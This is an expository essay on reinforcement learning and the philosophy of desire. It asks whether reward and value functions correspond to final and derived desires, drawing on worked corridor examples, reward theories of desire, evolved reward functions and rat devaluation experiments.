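# Reward, value functions and where final ends reside in reinforcement learners

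## Reward, value and two kinds of desire

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts toward actions that bring more reward in the long run. Engineers have used the method to train programs to play board and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

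Reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it, so many reinforcement learners also learn value, an estimate of future reward. A chess program rewarded only for winning still needs a way to compare middle-game positions, and value estimates provide one.

People tend to describe reinforcement learners as wanting things. They say that an agent wants to win, and that it wants a strong position because strong positions lead to wins. Philosophers have long distinguished wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, and the mathematical distinction between reward and value seems to match this one. Whether it does depends on how particular agents store and use reward and value.

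### States, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions a. A transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for picking actions.

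In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor with three places in a row: start, door and food. From the start it can step forward to the door or stay put. From the door it can step forward to the food or go back. Reaching the food brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step brings 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through a similar example, a line of five cells with a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end.

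The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Let γ be 0.9. An agent that steps forward from the door collects a reward of 1 immediately, so its return is 1. An agent at the start collects 0 on its first step and 1 on its second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it first waits at the start for one step, its return is 0.81.

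A value function gives the return an agent can expect, averaged over whatever chance there is in the surroundings and in the policy. There are two common versions, one for states and one for actions:

V_π(s) = E_π[G | s₀ = s]

Q_π(s, a) = E_π[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

V is the expected return from being in a state and following policy π from there. Q is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following π afterward. For the policy of always stepping forward, V(door) = 1 and V(start) = 0.9. No policy does better in the corridor, so these are also the optimal values, written V*. The food itself has value 0 because value includes only rewards still to come, and the run ends at the food.

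Nobody has to add up whole futures to find these numbers. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of its neighbors:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the best available sum of the reward an action brings now and the discounted worth of wherever the action leads. The bracket is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). Here it is for every choice in the corridor:

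| Place | Action | Reward now | Discounted value of next place | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Forward | 0 | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Start | Stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Door | Forward | 1 | 0.9 × 0 | 1 |
| Door | Back | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |

An agent that takes the action with the highest Q walks straight to the food, but this depends on the discount γ. Murphy shows that on the five-cell line, only the last step before the goal has any value when γ = 0. When γ = 1, every action is worth 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the agent can't use the values to choose a direction.

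### Learning values and acting on them

An agent usually starts out knowing neither the transition rule nor the reward function. Temporal-difference learning lets it estimate values from experience anyway. After a step from s to s′ that brings reward r, the agent adjusts its old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The step size α sets how much of the gap the agent closes at each update.

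Suppose α is 0.5, every estimate begins at 0, and the agent walks the corridor repeatedly. On the first run, the step to the door changes nothing because the door's estimate is still 0, and the step to the food raises V(door) to 0.5. On the second run, the step to the door raises V(start) to 0.225, and the step to the food raises V(door) to 0.75. After the third run the estimates are 0.45 and 0.875, and with more runs they approach 0.9 and 1. The step from the start never reaches the food, so all of the start's value comes from the door's estimate.

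Agents use such estimates differently. A model-free agent stores values or a trained policy and looks them up when choosing. At the start, it compares a cached 0.9 for going forward with a cached 0.81 for staying, and neither number contains any information about food. A model-based agent learns the transition rule and the reward function, then uses them to compute that going forward leads to the door and going forward again leads to the food, which brings a reward of 1. Many real systems combine the two methods.

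Actor–critic agents have a policy, called the actor, and a separate learned value function, called the critic, which estimates future reward. During training, the agent makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

### Wanting a thing for itself, and wanting it for what it brings

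Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) offers two possible explanations. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case she wants them for their own sake and has a final desire. Or she may care about her health and believe that vegetables are good for it, and may even dislike the taste. She then has a derived desire, because she wants the vegetables for something else she expects them to lead to. If a doctor persuaded her that vegetables did nothing for her health, she would lose her reason to choose them in the second case but not in the first.

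Philosophers more often call these two kinds of desire "intrinsic" and "instrumental". A single desire can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

The reward–desire mapping is the thesis that reward corresponds to final desire and learned value to derived desire. On this view, the agent in the corridor has food as its final end and wants the door because it leads to food. Marklund and colleagues apply the same pairing to people, using a reward function to represent a person's terminal goals and a value function to represent the future reward that person anticipates.

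The reward half of the thesis is related to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a set of goals must meet for this to be true, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that these conditions exclude goals that a person cannot compare or cannot measure on one scale. Even where the conditions hold, the hypothesis is not enough to support the mapping, because showing that some reward function could represent a goal does not show that an agent trained on that reward has the goal.

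Still, people find the mapping attractive because value is defined in terms of reward, but not the reverse. Without any rewards in the corridor, every value would be 0. Once the rewards, the transition rule and the discount are fixed, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, which determines the optimal values. Derived desires look much like that. Alice's wish to eat vegetables follows from what she finally wants and what she believes about vegetables.

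Values also rise and fall as the strengths of instrumental desires do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person's instrumental desire grows with the strength of the desire behind it and with how useful the means appears. Similarly, doubling the reward for food doubles the values of the door and the start to 2 and 1.8. If the reward keeps its original size but the last step succeeds only half the time, with failure ending the run, the values drop to 0.5 and 0.45. The table's two middle columns can also represent the father's mixed motive, since an action can bring some reward now and lead to more later, and Q adds the two together.

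That last point also shows that "value is derived desire" is slightly imprecise. The Q-value of stepping from the door to the food is 1, all of it immediate reward. Only the second term of an action's value, the discounted value of the next state, is strictly derived.

Discounting fits less well. The food is as certain from the start as from the door, but the start has a lower value because it is one step farther away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may be more willing to act for a child's welfare when the benefit comes now than when it comes in a month, and suggests that this probably doesn't change how much the person wants the child to do well. A discounted value combines how large a reward is and how soon it comes into one number.

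A deeper mismatch lies in how derived desires arise. On the encyclopedia's account, a person who wants an end comes to want the means by reasoning, perhaps unconsciously, that the means would make the end more likely. The temporal-difference learner in the corridor only made a small adjustment, after each step, to its value estimate for the place it had just left. It ended up with the values that correct reasoning would have given it, but it has no belief that the door leads to food, so nothing in it connects its preference for the door to the end that the preference serves. Defenders of the mapping can reply that this difference concerns only how the values came about. Whether the missing belief matters becomes clear when something changes.

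### Primary and secondary reinforcers

Psychologists who study animal learning made a similar distinction before computer scientists did. A primary reinforcer, such as food, strengthens behavior through innate mechanisms that evolved. A secondary reinforcer is a stimulus that gains this power by repeatedly preceding a primary reinforcer or another secondary one. A classic example is a click that always precedes food.

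Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, matches these to the two quantities in a learning program. The reward signal corresponds to primary reward. The predictions of an adaptive critic (the critic of the actor–critic design) mimic secondary reinforcement, because a rise in predicted return itself acts as a reward. On the second run through the corridor, the agent gets no reward for reaching the door, yet the temporal-difference error on that step is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. An actor learning from that error would become more inclined to step forward from the start, as it would if reaching the door were rewarded.

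Barto distinguishes a reward from a reward signal. A reward, in the psychologist's sense, is an object or event, such as a piece of food. The number in the equations is a reward signal, which is closer to the output of a reward system in the brain. Barto also cautions that the agent in the theory is only the part of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. The mechanism that produces the reward signal belongs to that part's environment, even when it is inside the same skull. So, on the usual way of drawing the boundary, what is supposed to fix the agent's final ends lies outside the agent. Theories of what reward is in a mind differ on what this implies.

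Researchers call a reward intrinsic when an agent receives it for something like curiosity or play. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis class such rewards as primary, rather than as secondary rewards learned because exploring tends to turn up food. Their reason is that children explore very soon after birth, too early to have learned much of a link between exploring and any primary reward. Classing these rewards as primary puts curiosity on the same side of the mapping as hunger.

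They also describe a simulation in which a search program picks the reward function. A learner moves about a grid with two boxes that hold food when closed, and the search scores each of 54,000 candidate reward functions by how much food the learner eats over its lifetime. The candidates can base reward on whether the boxes are open as well as on hunger. If the search settles on a reward for opening boxes, it does so because opening boxes leads to more eating, but for the learner opening boxes is a primary reward. In the same way, something that evolution or an engineer selects because it is useful can be a final end for the creature that pursues it.

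### Three questions for any learner

The mapping is a single claim about many kinds of agent, but these agents differ in which quantity they consult when choosing, what happens to their choices when the end changes, and whether their behavior could reveal the difference between a final and a derived desire.

In the corridor, what determines a choice depends on the kind of agent. A model-free agent at the start only compares the stored values 0.9 and 0.81. A planner uses the reward in its model. A trained actor uses its action probabilities, without using reward or value. Anyone who thinks a final desire has to play some part in the choices it explains will hesitate to say that the model-free agent or the actor has a final desire for reward, because reward shaped their stored numbers during training but is not used when they choose afterward.

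If the food then spoils, reaching it brings a reward of 0. A planner that learns this computes a value of 0 for the door and the start before taking another step. Cached values stay at 1 and 0.9 until the agent walks the corridor again and corrects them. A derived desire ought to fade once the person learns that the end is no longer worth having, and only the planner behaves that way. Psychologists have run a version of this test, known as devaluation, on rats.

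Behavior can be weak evidence of which kind of desire an agent has. Alice's choice of vegetables fits both explanations, so watching her choose them again would not help. The same problem arises in the corridor if a second agent gets the usual reward for food plus 0.1 each time it steps from the start to the door. Stepping forward is still the best action in both places, so the second agent walks the same route as the first, although only the second gets a reward at the door. If the food reward is removed and both agents relearn, the first has no reason to prefer any action to another, while the second moves back and forth between the start and the door until the run ends.

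## What in a learner could count as its final desires

The two agents in the corridor walk the same route, although only one of them gets a reward at the door. We can't tell what each wants for its own sake by watching them, so a theory of final desire must rest on something else, perhaps what the agent learns from or how it came to be that way. The reward–desire mapping bases final desires on the reward function. But animals have no explicitly written reward function, and people who agree that animals learn by reinforcement disagree about what plays the role of reward in them and whether that is what the animals want.

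### Whatever drives the learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder set out the reward theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is anything that triggers reinforcement learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he matches a step. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, most likely because it was a sign of something he wants for its own sake, such as his partner's approval. The desire is a lasting feature of how his reward system is organized, so he has it even when he is asleep.

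The theory's main attraction is that it separates wanting from merely doing. Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who turns on every radio he finds, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on. On the reward theory he lacks the desire, because a bare disposition to act need not drive any learning. The theory also deals with discounting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if learning is what makes something a desire, the desire can stay equally strong while its effects on action rise and fall. The agent in the corridor can want food just as much at the start as at the door, even though the stored value is 0.9 at the start and 1 at the door.

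Critics find the price high. A creature that could neither move nor feel would have desires as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Schroeder's answer is that desire is a natural kind, something whose nature science has to discover. On his reading of the neuroscience, one structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with desire, so desire is whatever that system does, however odd the consequences. Applied to machines, the theory has a consequence in the other direction. A trained policy that no longer learns seems to have no intrinsic desires, however skillfully it acts. (The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued for the related claim that reward is not what trained policies aim at.)

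A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes the step from reward to desire. Schroeder argues that learning theory reveals what reward is, and therefore what desire is, because being rewarded means getting something one desires. The reviewer replies that this argument uses "reward" in two senses, since in the laboratory the word means whatever strengthens behavior, with or without awareness, but in ordinary speech it means something a person deserves or knowingly works for. The reviewer also objects to the theory's treatment of hunger. Because appetite comes and goes, Schroeder classes the desire for food as instrumental and assigns the final desire to brain mechanisms that hold blood sugar and salt near fixed levels. On this account, a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to steady blood chemistry.

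Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder picked the wrong state. The system tracks both the reward arriving now and the reward expected next, and Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to the first. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys earned apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. After practice, the neurons fired at the light, and the juice produced no extra activity. Pober argues that a desire has to move the animal before it gets what it wants, and that only expected reward is active early enough to do that. On this view, to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding.

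Pober illustrates the difference with two characters. Homer's mouth waters at a candy bar he loved as a child, but when he tastes it he finds it far too sweet. Marge dreads frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the candy. Arpaly and Schroeder can soften this by saying that each had a more general desire and a false belief about what would satisfy it. On Pober's theory, Homer wanted the candy and Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them, which is how most people would describe the two cases.

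Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as sunshine tomorrow, and differ only in what a person should do when the world doesn't match that content. The person should revise a belief, but should change the world to satisfy a desire. This seems a fair answer, but it weakens the mapping. The object of the desire is still something directly rewarding, but the state that makes it a desire is now a prediction, which is closer to a value function than to a reward. According to the original theory, the agent in the corridor wants food before its first run, whereas according to Pober's, it acquires the desire only after that run, once reaching the door makes it expect something.

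### Innate signals

Unlike the reward theory, nativism limits what can serve as a reward. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes nativism as identifying reward with signals that certain stimuli trigger innately, the standard examples being calorie-rich food, sex and bodily harm. A $20 bill attracts people only because they have learned what it leads to. Nativism fits temporal-difference learning very well, because the algorithm needs a stable number that responds to identifiable events, and an inborn response to sugar provides one.

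De Font-Reaulx raises two problems for the view that reward determines people's final desires. The first is that people would want science and love only as means to food, sex and safety, an old complaint against the theory that people only ever want pleasure. The second is that if the signal itself is what counts, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Yet people treat such behavior as a disorder and can resist it on reflection.

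Nativists can answer the first complaint by adding to the list. Singh, Lewis and colleagues collect further evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that animals are born with exploration as an end. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. A click that predicts food stops reinforcing behavior unless food keeps following it, but the chance to explore keeps reinforcing behavior without any such pairing. To answer the objection about the button, a nativist can distinguish the reward from the reward signal and say that the creature's end is the food, while the signal only marks its arrival. That reply makes nativism somewhat less simple, because the theory then has to explain why the signal is about food rather than sweetness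 or whatever else sets it off.

### Rewards that evolution would choose

If innate rewards come from evolution, one might expect them to track reproductive success as closely as possible. Singh and colleagues show why they need not. They define an optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r of E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of a whole lifetime in which the learner uses reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. The learner learns only from r and never observes F.

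The search over reward functions mentioned earlier, for a learner with two food boxes, illustrates the definition. Barriers divide the 6 × 6 grid into four rooms, and the boxes are in two of the grid's corners. When the learner opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the learner has to eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the learner satiated for one step. In the "constant" condition, the learner lives for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the "step" condition, it lives for 20,000 steps, and the boxes are empty for the first half.

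The researchers compared the best of all the candidate reward functions with the best "fitness-based" one, which could only distinguish having just eaten from not having eaten. The winners were as follows:

| Learner's situation | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
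| Hungry, one open and one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed and one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions the best reward function rewards the hungry learner more for having just opened a box than for anything else it can do without eating. Averaged over 200 sampled environments, learners with these rewards ate more than learners with the fitness-based ones. In the step condition, this is because the fitness-based learner gets −0.01 whatever it does for 10,000 steps, while the other learns where the boxes are and how to open them, and is ready when the food appears. It also learns to run back and forth between the boxes, while the fitness-based learner mostly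 waits beside one of them for it to close. The researchers chose the closing probability to make running between the boxes worthwhile, so the experiment shows that such rewards can evolve but not how common they are.

The step condition makes it especially clear that opening boxes is an end for the learner, because it spends half its life opening boxes that provide no food. The learner works out the route to the boxes during its lifetime, and the values it stores for places along that route derive from reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, and that some rewards are just more directly connected to fitness than others.

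### Goals that people acquire

People also work for things evolution could not have anticipated, such as a proof of the Goldbach conjecture. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. A program playing a video game receives its points through a dedicated channel, but nature has no such channel. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. Evolved mechanisms can do this for hunger, but it is harder to explain through them why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam.

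Their proposal extends an old idea about bodily needs. An animal has setpoints for food, water and warmth, and reward is whatever brings it closer to them. If h is its present internal state, h′ its state after acting and g the setpoint, then

r = ‖g − h‖ − ‖g − h′‖

Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoint is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces that to 2.24, for a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, for a reward of 0.16. Once the animal has drunk enough water, food brings the larger reward, although the food and water have not changed. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people add setpoints of their own during life, for things like financial stability, professional status and moral worth. The setpoints would then be the final desires, and reward would measure progress toward them.

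Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose how a goal could come to serve as a reward function. At first, a person has to keep in working memory what counts as success, which takes effort and slows learning. With consistent practice, the person forms a simplified rule for what counts as success, a "compressed" reward function, and no longer depends on working memory in the same way.

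De Font-Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress. People presumably learn their new final goals. But learning needs a target, something that makes one outcome better than another, and a final goal was supposed to be that target. If an earlier goal provides the target, we have to ask what target was used to learn the earlier goal.

One answer is that some kinds of learning create new ends even though they aim at nothing beyond innate reward. Rigoli (2026) argues in *On the origin of the reward function* that conditioned reinforcement does this. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in 2005, rats repeatedly saw a visual cue followed by sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so the sugar lost its appeal. When the rats later got a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it, which they should not have done if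 they wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar.

Rigoli explains this in two steps. During conditioning, the cue acquires a cached value V through the rule V ← V + α(R − V), where R is the innate reward that follows it. Later, when the animal makes a decision, that cached value enters the reward function, so the animal seeks the cue for its own sake. The regress stops because the first step needs only an innate reward. People can also acquire ends through imitation, by adopting the ends that someone else pursues. Rigoli speculates that a person who has come to value attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to parents might generalize to an abstract end, valuing tradition as such, though nobody has tested this.

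The rats' behavior can also be explained without a new end, however. The temporal-difference learner in the corridor would still work to reach the door after the food had spoiled, because its out-of-date value for the door would still raise its predicted return when it arrived. A new end would keep motivating the animal, unlike an out-of-date estimate, but conditioned reinforcers fade after enough presentations without the innate reward. Rigoli replies that fading need not mean the value has gone, since conditioned responses that have died out in one place can return in another, but concedes that it is unknown whether acquired ends behave the same way. A 1980 study by Robert Rescorla provides somewhat better evidence for acquired ends. Animals learned that a visual cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the visual cue. After the food lost its appeal, they stopped responding to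 the visual cue but went on responding to the tone. This suggests that a cue two steps removed from the food can keep its value after the food loses its own, although Rescorla measured conditioned responses to the tone and not whether the animals would work to hear it.

### Evidence about something else

De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism distinguishes the simple signal that updates an agent's stored values from what the agent is ultimately trying to get. He thinks nativists and defenders of goals make the mistake of expecting one thing to be both. On his view, reward signals are innate and simple, but they are only evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximize. He compares reward signals to light on the retina, which updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, even though the estimate is about the tree and not the retina.

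The formal version adds a hidden parameter θ to the Markov decision process. This parameter fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each transition, and the agent's target becomes

V*_θ(s) = max over a of E[ u_θ(s, a, s′) + γV*_θ(s′) ]

The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the transition and on θ. An ideal agent would keep a probability for every possible θ, update these by Bayes' rule and average its value estimates over them. A simpler agent can put o where the reward used to go:

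V(s) ← V(s) + α[ o + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

This still converges on the right values, given a separate stored value for each state and the usual technical conditions, if the signal is correct on average:

E[ o | s, a, s′ ] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

Suppose the food in the corridor has a basic value of 1, but the signal on reaching it is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The stored values still settle at 1 for the door and 0.9 for the start, provided the step size shrinks over time. If the food is instead a doughnut with a basic value of 0.2 and the signal is always 1, the stored values settle at the same numbers, which are now wrong, and further experience will not correct them. De Font-Reaulx's own example of this failure is a creature whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. The ordinary decision process is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value.

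Evidentialism easily handles the case of a button that produces endless reward, because an agent that manufactures its own signal is only giving itself misleading evidence. De Font-Reaulx, writing online as paul dfr, adds that an agent unsure of its signal has reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it may later learn that it was pursuing the wrong thing.

A critic of evidentialism could ask what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx denies that it has to be a real property of the world. He imagines Kurt, who organizes his life around holiness. An observer can explain everything Kurt does by supposing that he estimates and pursues holiness, even if nothing is holy. The corridor learner, however, performs the same arithmetic whether the number it receives is its end or evidence of its end, so evidentialism needs agents that can question their signals. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who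 wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less without taking a bite. A nativist could reply that the label predicts some innately bad outcome. To decide between the two views, we would need a case in which someone distrusts a signal without expecting any other signal to be worse.

If evidentialism is right, the reward–desire mapping fails. De Font-Reaulx holds that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state serves the same function, tracking expected basic value.

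### How the agent divides up the world

All of these answers take the agent's set of states for granted. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a person's values are in the states themselves. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who rejects the religion's rules. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, where someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. According to Aronowitz, Masha still partly values her former way of life, because she still sorts her options by its categories.

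For some agents this would be a mistake. A designer who wants a robot to get out of hedge mazes can fix the reward first and then choose the state space c that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computing they take. This means maximizing U(π_c) − cost(c), where π_c is the best policy the robot can form with c. The robot needs a floor plan but can ignore the height of the hedges, which a hedge-trimming robot would have to represent. The state space here only reflects the reward. Aronowitz argues that human state spaces have other sources. In a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, a difference that matches how the two languages use verbs of motion and that the viewers' current rewards would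 not predict.

A defender of the mapping can accept all this and say that Masha has a poor map, not a leftover value. Aronowitz answers with the example of Hamza, who cares about birds but sorts windows into single-pane and double-pane, even though he knows that the coating matters more to birds. On the standard view, Hamza ought to sort windows better. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent and thinks he could resolve the conflict either by changing his categories or by caring less about birds. On this view, people can learn values from the categories they pick up. For example, a man who picks up his bird-loving brother's categories gains some reason to care about birds, though Aronowitz is unsure how intuitive this is.

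The evidence is better for the first half of the argument than for the second. Language clearly affects how people divide events, but the French viewers' key presses don't suggest that they care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz also found no study that tests whether abandoned values persist in a person's categories. The weaker claim that goals and categories shape each other is easier to defend. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews findings that setting a goal changes how people represent situations and actions as well as outcomes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes a computational framework in which a state representation and a reward function emerge together from a goal.

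### When stored values and current rewards disagree

The model-free agent in the corridor still sets off for the food after it has spoiled, because its stored values have not been updated. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the agent no longer wants the food, since the food no longer produces a positive learning signal, and it is moved by an outdated prediction. They describe addiction similarly. Drugs make the reward system overestimate what the next dose will bring, so addicts pursue it more strongly than their desire for it warrants and are less to blame. On Pober's theory, the inflated prediction is the desire, so the agent wants the food until its expectations fall, and addicts cannot be excused on the ground that their pursuit exceeds their desire. The two theories predict the same behavior in the corridor and differ only in how they describe it.

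Nativists agree with Arpaly and Schroeder about the food, and they also expect the door to stop attracting the agent once enough visits have ended badly. If Rigoli is right, the door may have become an end, in which case the agent would learn a new action that led only to the door and might keep wanting the door long after the food was gone. For the learner with the boxes, emptying them for good would defeat the purpose for which the search selected its rewards, but opening them would still be rewarded as before. Its preference for opening boxes would therefore stay up to date even though its stored value for eating became outdated.

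Evidentialism predicts that an agent will revise the door's value at a speed that depends on what made a meal bad. It should revise less if it has a cold and cannot taste properly, and more if it can see mold, because it treats reward as evidence. A temporal-difference learner with a step size of 0.5 cuts the value from 1 to 0.5 after one bad meal, whatever the cause. Aronowitz looks instead at the agent's categories. If an agent stops caring about food but still divides the corridor into places near food and places far from it, it is in something like Masha's position. It could settle the conflict by redrawing its map or by coming to care about food again.

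## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

The corridor agent that sets off for spoiled food has a counterpart in animal experiments. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) identifies the foods as sugar pellets and grain pellets. After training, the experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill when they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. This was the earned food for one group and the free food for a control group.

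The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. If it had, a rat could have tasted a pellet it now disliked and learned on the spot to stop pressing. Without pellets, any difference between the groups had to come from earlier learning. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must therefore have learned which food the lever produced.

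Perez and Dickinson call an action goal-directed when it rests on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes that outcome. By this standard, the rats had a derived desire to press. It weakened when they stopped wanting the pellets, much as Alice would lose interest in vegetables if she stopped caring about her health.

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that longer training removes this sensitivity. After 100 rewarded presses, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than controls. After 500, they pressed about as much as controls, even though they would not eat the pellets. Psychologists call behavior habitual when it does not change with the value of its outcome.

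The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so beyond a certain rate extra presses bring nothing. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on the two schedules so that each press was equally likely to produce food. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. Perez and Dickinson propose that rats learn that pressing causes food by experiencing more food during spells of faster pressing, which interval schedules mostly prevent. A stored average of reward per press would be the same in both groups, so on its own it can't explain the difference.

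### A planner beside a cache

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs a planner alongside a store of cached values. They linked the planner to the prefrontal cortex and the cache to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine.

The two come apart in the corridor once the agent knows that the food has spoiled. With a step size of 0.5, their values run as follows:

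| | Cached Q(start, forward) | Cached Q(door, forward) | Planner's value, both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food spoils | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| After one more pass | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After two more passes | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0 |

The start's value does not change on the first pass, because the door's value is still 1 when the agent reaches the door. The door's lower value affects the start only on the second pass, when the start's value becomes 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9) = 0.675. These numbers assume that the agent keeps walking forward. An agent free to choose would turn around at the door on the second pass, because its cached value for going back is still 0.81, even though going back leads to nothing worth having either.

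The cached values in the table would be the same if the food were still good but had stopped arriving, since the reward is 0 in both cases. Adams and Dickinson therefore needed a control group. Rats that rely on cached values should slow down during the test whether or not they still like the pellets, so persistence alone is weak evidence, and the main evidence is the difference between the groups.

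Daw and colleagues also had to say which system controls behavior when the two disagree. In their model, each system keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the variance of that distribution measures how uncertain the system is. The agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance:

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_tree(s, a) if Var(Q_tree) < Var(Q_cache), and otherwise the mean of Q_cache(s, a)

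"Tree" refers to the branching set of futures that the planner searches. The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), so it picks better actions more often, and a larger β makes its choices more consistent.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the cache's, because a single experience changes them throughout the tree, while the cache's estimates are updated one step back at a time. But searching is error-prone, and the model adds some noise for every step of search. Neither system's estimates ever become fully certain, because the task might change and old evidence gradually counts for less. After long training with one lever, the cache's estimates become more certain for pressing, which is two steps from the food. The planner's estimates remain more certain for the last step, when the rat puts its head into the food tray. With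 two levers and two foods, the rat's experience is spread more thinly, and the planner's estimates remain more certain for pressing too.

Rats show this pattern. After extensive training, their lever presses become insensitive to devaluation of the food, but the presses stay sensitive when a rat has learned two actions for two foods. Visits to the food tray also seem to stay sensitive, though Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence for this is weaker. Brain damage affects the two systems separately, as expected. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive after only moderate training.

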